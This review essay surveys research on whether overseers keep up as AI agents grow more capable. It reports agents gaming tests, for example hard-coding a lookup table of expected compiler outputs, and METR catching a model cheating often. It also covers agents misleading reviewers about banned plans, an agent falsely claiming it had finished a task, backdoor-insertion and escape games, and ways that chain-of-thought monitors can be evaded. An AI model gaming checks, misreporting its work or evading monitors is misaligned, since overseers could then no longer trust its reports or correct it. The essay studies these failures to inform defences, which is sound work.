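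Gao and colleagues found less cause for concern when they optimised language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gave better answers at the start and gained less from the optimisation. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models, and their gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of movement from their starting points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so a less capable model may exploit some crude flaws more.

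The two experiments differ in what the agents could do. Pan's larger networks could find driving tactics that the smaller ones apparently couldn't. Both of Gao's models could only write answers, and neither was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down once models can do this. Both papers measure how much true value agents lose as they optimise a proxy, which is closer to measuring how often agents cheat than how hard their cheating is to foresee.

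### How often recent models cheat

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, gives agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features without adding new requirements. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group the results, while a hidden test would check both in one query. The hacking gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

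Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several models from other developers. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though even the strongest model did worse on the hidden tests. On this evidence, passing the visible tests is a more reliable sign that a program works when a more capable model wrote it.

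However, the researchers ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that doesn't require writing programs. It is a poor measure of an agent's ability to search for unusual plans over several hours. For the programs they inspected by hand, they grouped the models by a coding benchmark instead, and the stronger group again produced more genuine solutions. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show how the most capable agents would behave when the tests are easy to cheat.

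The hacking gap also reflects both cheating and incompetence. In the most common failure, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A weak programmer could produce the same database without trying to exploit the tests, and deliberate exploits were rare. Stronger models may therefore have a smaller gap mostly because they are better programmers, so the smaller gap doesn't show whether they cheat less.

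People also give stronger models longer tasks, and longer tasks had larger gaps. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks still had large gaps. If a company switches to a better model and gives it tasks ten times as long, the overall effect on its programs is hard to predict.

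More search did not reliably close the gap either. In several settings, the worst runs got worse as agents took more steps. On a task to build a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run, one search produced a genuine attempt of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, the agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version only looked up answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

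In this case, the gap between the proxy and the true value widened, and the true value itself also fell. Much as in the best-of-N example, a rare exploit replaced an honest plan once the search found it. But storing the expected answers is one of the oldest ways to cheat on a test, so the exploit would not have surprised an experienced overseer.

An overseer could try to prevent this by adding more tests. When Zhao and colleagues made some of the combined tests visible, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. On several other tasks, it hardly changed. Better tests seem to help more when an agent could build the right program but hasn't had a reason to than when the task is beyond its ability.

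METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol points the other way from SpecBench. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. If they were discarded, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

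Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few changed results on the longest tasks can move the estimate a long way. The confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate already ran from 5 to 40 hours. The ratio of 24 therefore does not mean that the model cheated 24 times as often as others.

Still, Sol, the public model with the highest cheating rate METR had detected, was also among the most capable of its time. Both results can be right because SpecBench measures how far visible scores overstate a program's quality, while METR looks for recognisable attempts to cheat. A model can become a better programmer and also more willing to steal the answers. But one model with a high rate doesn't establish a trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus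 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain why Sol stood out, and developers' choices in training may matter as much.

METR's count also includes only the cheating that METR noticed. It is evidence that models cheat often on some tests, but not that their methods are beyond human understanding. The methods METR reported, such as extracting hidden source code, are easy to recognise once somebody has seen them.

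### How hard the cheating is to foresee

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, representing the work of over 100 researchers. Some systems bypassed human oversight of physical tasks. An agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game that made it appear to have succeeded.

The accounts show that a system can surprise the experts who built it, even in a game or a laboratory task with clear rules. They support the first premise of the argument that oversight gets harder, which is that agents find plans their overseers did not. They don't show how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising and there is no count of the unsurprising runs. Dharna and colleagues also argue that modern language models can "supercharge" older failures, but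 their evidence is a set of case studies, which can't show whether surprises become more common as models improve.

Wentworth's point about flaws that nobody can recognise also applies to the collection, which includes only exploits that someone recognised. The 26 accounts are good evidence for the enumeration reading, on which nobody can list every bad plan in advance, but they are no evidence for the recognition reading.

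The same kind of search that produced the exploits also produced many useful surprises. Over 40 days of training, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening patterns that Go players had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of new ones, which professionals now study.

An agent's failures are easier to foresee if it makes the same mistake each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether failures become more systematic or more erratic as models improve. They split error into bias² + variance and call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". A model's error is all bias if it chooses the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts at a question, and mostly variance if it picks a different answer almost every time.

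Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

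Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though that trend was noisy. A model can become more reliable overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from 25% to 67%.

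Erratic failures make a treacherous turn less likely, since an agent that changes course at random can't easily carry out a long deception. Such an agent is also less likely to exploit the gaps in a safeguard repeatedly. Averaging several attempts reduces erratic failures, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with up to 32 answers at a time. This works for a written answer but not for an email the agent has already sent. An overseer would also struggle to predict any single erratic failure, even if they knew the overall rate well.

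But the experiments don't test the case that most worries people about proxies, where the objective differs from what people want. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the two matched. They warn that when the objective is wrong, errors from that mismatch could dominate as models improve. A very capable driver with a badly designed pay scheme might make few random mistakes and cheat in the same way every day. The researchers measured how consistent failures are, which affects how hard they are to foresee, but not how often models cheat.

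Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed the quality of the evidence on a wider set of dangers in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including reward hacking, strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered enough of it and was likely to apply outside the laboratory.

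The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. Reward hacking got the same rating, based on two studies in which models that learned simple forms of gaming went on to tamper with their rewards directly. Standard countermeasures did not fully stop the tampering, but it was rare, and nobody had confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions. The review therefore offers limited evidence on how often models cheat and doesn't measure how hard their cheating is to foresee.

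The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents in SpecBench. It also selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. None of the studies rated highly on whether its findings would apply in real use. According to the review, probably no responsible experiment could rate highly on this for the most dangerous properties. Incidents in real use can supply some of this missing evidence. The section "Whether failures in use are found and repaired in time" covers them, along with tests of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its assigned scope.

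## Whether the overseer's gains keep up with the agent's

An exploit does little harm if somebody catches it in time, so the effect of a larger set of plans depends partly on how fast overseers improve. The five-premise argument assumes that the overseer stays the same, while the hopeful reply assumes that agents and overseers improve together. Researchers have begun to test which assumption is closer to the truth by having AI models of different strengths play against each other.

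### Both sides on one scale

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between models. One side plays an agent that tries to evade oversight, and the other plays an overseer that tries to stop it. The paper rates both sides with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' scores. If the agent's score is g points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)). The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal, 24% of the time at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

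Engels and colleagues gave each model two scores in every game, one as an agent and one as an overseer, because a model that is good at spotting hidden flaws in code may be bad at hiding them. They then compared these scores with the model's general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They described the link between general and task-specific skill with a line in three parts. The line starts flat, because a model with too little general skill can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help it. Above some level, its task score rises at a constant rate with its general score. At a higher level the line goes flat again, because the model already plays as well as anyone could.

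A counting game shows why the line goes flat. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Once a model has worked this out, being smarter doesn't help it play better. When Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, the scores roughly followed the three-part line.

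The slope of the middle part is the number of task points each side gains for every point of general capability. Suppose the slope is two for overseers and one for agents. If both models improve by 100 general points, the overseer gains 200 task points and the agent gains 100, so the balance shifts 100 points in the overseer's favour. If the slopes were swapped, the same improvement would shift the balance 100 points in the agent's favour.

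### Who gained more in four games

Engels and colleagues used up to 14 models in four games. In one of them, Mafia, a player secretly eliminates a villager each night, and each day the players discuss whom they suspect and vote somebody out. The villagers acted as overseers and gained more from general skill than the killer did.

In the debate game, the judge was the overseer. Judges improved with general skill on three of the four sets of questions, while the debaters' scores stayed about the same. On the fourth set, neither side improved much.

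Agents gained more than overseers in a game called Backdoor Code. The agent altered a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input, and the overseer looked for signs of tampering. Stronger agents won more often because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect than one from a weaker model.

In the last game, Wargames, the agent tried to escape from a fictional AI company over five simulated months and a monitor tried to prevent it. Another model narrated the events and decided who had won. Greater general skill helped monitors win but did not help agents, perhaps because stronger and weaker agents tried much the same strategies. The game therefore provides little evidence about what happens when greater capability gives an agent new plans.

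### A chain of overseers

A weak overseer might supervise a much stronger agent through a chain of models in between. The overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to the agent. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the agent's general score is 400 points above the overseer's, and each general point is worth one task point on both sides. If models are as good at overseeing as at evading oversight, the task gap is also 400 points, and a direct check succeeds 1/(1 + 10) = 9% of the time. With a model halfway between the two, the direct check could be replaced by two checks, each across a gap of 200 points. Each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

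If the task favours overseers and every model scores 400 points higher as an overseer than as an agent, this advantage cancels the gap in a direct check, which then succeeds half the time. With two checks, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each and wins each 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four checks, the overseer is 300 points ahead in each and wins each 85% of the time, but it has to win all four, so the chain succeeds 52% of the time.

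| Checks in the chain | Chance that all succeed, no head start | Chance that all succeed, 400-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

More checks make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues proved that when a task strongly favours overseers, the best number of checks approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400. For a gap of 400 points, this limit is about 2.3, so two or three checks would be best.

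In this calculation, task design matters at least as much as the capability gap. A 400-point head start for the overseer raises the success of a direct check from 9% to 50%, while halving the gap raises it only to 24%. Developers usually don't want a less capable agent, but they can often choose a task that is easier to oversee, for instance by requiring short programs with one clear purpose. The advantages developers have over employers, such as being able to replay an agent's decisions, could also give overseers a head start.

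Engels and colleagues ran the same calculation on the scores from their own games, using the best number of checks for each game. These are the results for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Side that gained more from general skill | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Agent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

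A judge in Debate who tosses a coin picks the right answer half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins, so Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its overseers gained more from capability, presumably because the game favoured the agent so heavily to begin with. When the agent starts far ahead, an overseer can improve faster than the agent and still lose for a long time.

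All four rates are also extrapolations. The models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no match had a gap of 400. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest agents did not win significantly more than half their matches against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate comes from extending the fitted lines well beyond those matches.

The games were also simple. The backdoors would often have been obvious to people, and a model that describes an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. Engels and colleagues ran most of the matches between February and April 2025, using models much weaker than today's, and told the agents to misbehave. An agent that had learned through training to evade oversight might use plans that none of these models tried.

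### Whether a debate helps a weak judge

Unlike the other overseers in these games, the judge in a debate has help, because one of the debaters argues for the truth. Results are mixed on how much this helps. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models made weaker judges more accurate when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. That year, Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain in tasks where the judge could see everything. Some of the gain in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden passage.

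*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which a single model advised judges by arguing for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so they became less accurate as the adviser improved, which is what pessimists about oversight expect.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model. The strong model answered a coding or logic problem and argued for its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. The critic made no difference in the other two.

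The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an overseer benefits from a capable helper only while it can verify the helper's claims.

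A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. These judges seem to have gained simply from a second opinion, whereas in the theory of debate the judge gains because each round narrows the dispute. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are better critics themselves, so greater capability helped both sides.

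In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges did better than weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser did not help.

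The gain is less impressive than it looks because the judges chose between two statements, so a debate that left them guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. They were still wrong 42% of the time. Groups of people did somewhat better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy with weighted votes.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When not instructed to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When copies of one model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

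Weak judges may need a less adversarial method than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

Developers could also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that relies on an AI model's ratings. This is direct evidence that better oversight can reduce reward hacking, but it is the first such evidence.

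### Weak teachers and strong students

People who train a very capable model may have to grade work that they only partly understand. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by training a large model on answers from a smaller one. The large model often became more accurate than the smaller one, even though some of the answers it was trained on were wrong. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

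In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On average, the strong models started at 75.1% accuracy and their weak teachers scored 79.2%. After training on the teachers' answers, the strong models reached 82.5%. Training on correct answers would have taken them to 86.3%, so training on the teachers' flawed answers produced about two-thirds of that gain.

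This works partly because the student already knows a good deal, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. The student can also learn new facts from the teacher. Goel and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where the teacher and student made different mistakes.

Later studies extended the method to multi-step tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students that learned from a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports better results when the strong model skips the teacher's answers that would probably harm it.

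These experiments used tasks with known answers, and the students had no reason to exploit their teachers' errors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has such a reason, because it earns reward for whatever the teacher wrongly approves. The weak-to-strong results are therefore encouraging about honest mistakes, but they provide little evidence about agents that look for gaps in their supervision.

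### When monitors make the same mistakes

Extra monitors help most when they miss different things. Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

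One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, each AI overseer will become more reliable, but adding a second or third will help less.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models again made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

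Kim and colleagues also show how this affects AI judges. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It underrates more accurate models because it can't give credit for correct answers it doesn't know. An overseer with these faults would approve a flawed plan based on a misconception it shares and reject a sound plan based on knowledge it lacks.

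The overlap is also large in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas people's errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If every pair of forecasters has an error correlation of r and their errors are equally large, averaging n of them is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more such models can't raise that above 1.3. For a crowd of people with r = 0.2, the limit is five.

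However, none of these studies tested monitors on harmful plans. Two models may confuse the same historical dates and still notice different signs of fraud. Some answers counted as shared mistakes among accurate models may also be correct, because the answer key is wrong. The evidence makes it unsafe to assume that monitors fail independently, but it doesn't show how often they would all miss the same attack.

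### AI systems that do alignment research

Overseers could keep up more easily if AI also did the research on making models safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic on ten problems, including deception, reward hacking and flattery. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score from several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

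The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

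The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The comparison is stronger evidence that agents can easily test many ideas than that they have better ideas.

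Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the confirmed cases affected the reported methods. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model confirmed the cheating, so it may have overlooked tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating.

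In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on a general index, so the test provides little evidence about wide gaps in capability. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the audit score, which makes the 65% less informative about faults that the audit doesn't test for.

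All of this depends on having something to measure. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each experiment would take much longer. Capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, could then pull ahead. Unknown kinds of failure are a worse problem, because without a benchmark for them the agents have nothing to improve.

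Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important judgements are of this unmeasured kind. One example is whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has real power. If people's judgements on such questions are systematically wrong, training a research agent to win their approval will concentrate its errors where people are least likely to notice them, even if no agent is deceptive.

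Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false, that chance rises to about 5%. Research by copies of one agent is likely to share more assumptions than research by different people, and there may be far more of it to check.

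Bowkis and colleagues add that the number of possible misaligned strategies grows with capability, so there is more to test for. They argue for this but don't measure it. Their claim doesn't conflict with Anthropic's results, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that benchmarks can score. Together the papers suggest that AI will speed up the parts of safety research that people can measure long before it can be trusted with the rest.

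### Who checks the overseer

Developers already rely on AI overseers that no one has a good way to verify. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. It warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight, and lists methods for understanding and verifying it as a research priority.

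In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, every overseer tried to win, but a real monitor, even a capable one, might have aims of its own.

People can act as the final check, but their abilities don't grow when a new model comes out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) mainly warns that working with agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, and experienced programmers have treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

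Reviewers can become less vigilant as agents improve, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day. If one request in 100 is harmful, she sees two a day and stays in practice. If the agent improves until only one in 10,000 is harmful, she sees one every 50 working days, and by then she may have stopped looking for them. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies in which people who relied on AI lost some of the skills needed to notice mistakes.

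Their paper argues for a position and draws on research into many kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how many harmful actions human reviewers miss. A company could reduce some of the problems by rotating its reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and making the software slow them down before important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without such measures, poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers often train models on human feedback and a careless approval may teach the next agent that the action was acceptable.

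## Whether a more capable system's reasoning stays readable

Nobody can list every harmful plan in advance, but this could matter less if a monitor or human reviewer can read an agent's chain of thought. For comparison, a dispatcher who watches a van on a map has to guess why it stopped behind a warehouse. If he can also hear the driver thinking aloud, he may learn that she is hiding parcels there, even though he never imagined that she would. A reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning would still have to recognise that a plan is harmful.

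In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, to look for reward hacking in programming tasks. They found that this could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations, recommended more work on the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026), Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who said that investigators had few ways besides reading the agents' reasoning to piece together how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

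### Why a plan might appear in writing

Most language models are Transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers before producing the next piece. This limits how much a model can work out before it writes something down. To do a longer calculation, it writes an intermediate result and reads it back in, much as a person multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. The other is that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

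Training can also avoid giving a model an incentive to hide its reasoning. If developers grade only its answers, writing down a plan to cheat doesn't lower its grade. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company has tried to train its models this way. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

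But a model also computes inside its layers, and that computation doesn't appear in its written reasoning. If misbehaviour takes little reasoning, the model may not need to write any of the steps down. Korbak lists four developments that could make the written reasoning less useful. Its language could drift away from readable English, developers could train on it directly, training on the answers could change it indirectly, or new designs could move the reasoning out of text altogether.

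According to Schulz (2025), to rely on this kind of monitoring, developers would have to show that a model has no dangerous capability when it can't write out its reasoning, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible. If both claims held, any dangerous plan would leave a trace that the monitor could read. A more capable model could undermine the first claim by doing more reasoning without writing it out, and the second by writing in a way the monitor can't follow.

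### Measuring what a monitor can learn

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a way to test how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A chain of thought only has to contain enough for the monitor to make the prediction, even if it is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor an agent that writes an honest account in French.

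Some of the evaluations change one thing in the agent's situation and test whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the agent's behaviour. Suppose a model guessing at random among four answers picks D 25% of the time. Researchers then add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours D, and the model picks D 85% of the time. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. The researchers can't tell which individual D answers the hint caused, so they give the monitor full marks for detection if it attributes at least 71% of them to the hint.

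Other evaluations use mathematics problems that people can solve only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to find one of those theorems in the reasoning. A third group includes programming tasks that are supposed to be impossible. An agent whose code passes the tests anyway must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

If an agent cheats in one run out of 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time while catching no cheating. Guan and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of true cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears, rather than counting correct verdicts. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

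On this measure, models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and final answers, and monitors given all three usually did best. Monitors did poorly when they had only actions or a short chain of thought.

Most of the reasoning models tested were fairly easy to monitor. But in one environment, an agent whose tools had failed sometimes claimed to have finished the task anyway. In some of these cases its reasoning gave no sign of the lie, probably because a simple lie takes no planning. The researchers also used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's agents if the two used similar wording.

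In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably make agents harder to monitor overall. Monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, though it fell noticeably midway through one run. These two runs don't rule out a decline at larger scales.

The researchers then trained models to be hard to monitor, to test whether the evaluations could detect this. They rewarded one model for reasoning that revealed little about its later actions. Its chains of thought became much shorter and eventually included meaningless filler such as "Weasel". The evaluations detected the change easily. The researchers penalised another model only for mentioning three particular topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations and hardly changed on the others, so a narrower set of tests could have missed the drop.

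### Larger models and the monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it may need fewer written steps to reach the same answer. OpenAI tested this by training a family of models with amounts of computing that varied by up to a factor of 100. It gave them the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, then compared them at several levels of reasoning effort.

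A small model that reasoned for longer could perform about as well as a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. If the large model solves a problem in 500 words and the small one takes 5,000, for example, the monitor has ten times as much to read about the same decision. A developer who chose the small model would pay for more computing and might get slightly worse results. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax.

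The experiment supports the view that overseers can keep some advantage by design, but it doesn't show how large the tax would be for the most capable agents. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model did not fit the trend. On the hardest tasks, no smaller model can match the most capable one, however long it reasons, so a company that used a smaller model would have to give up some of the capability it wanted.

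More capable models were also generally better at monitoring GPT-5 Thinking, and reasoning models monitored better when they spent longer on it. The extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions. These results support the hope that a weak but trusted model could oversee a stronger one. But if the reasoning became unreadable, the overseer would lose that evidence and also gain less from giving the monitor more time.

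An overseer can also get more reasoning to read by asking follow-up questions. After its models had answered, OpenAI asked them questions such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning they wrote before replying to the follow-up. The replies alone helped less, so the models apparently disclosed less in their replies than in their reasoning.

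### Control over the written reasoning

A model that can control its chain of thought could keep a monitor from learning anything useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this ability in 13 models. Researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words.

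The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They understood it and often wrote that they were failing to comply, but they kept failing. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

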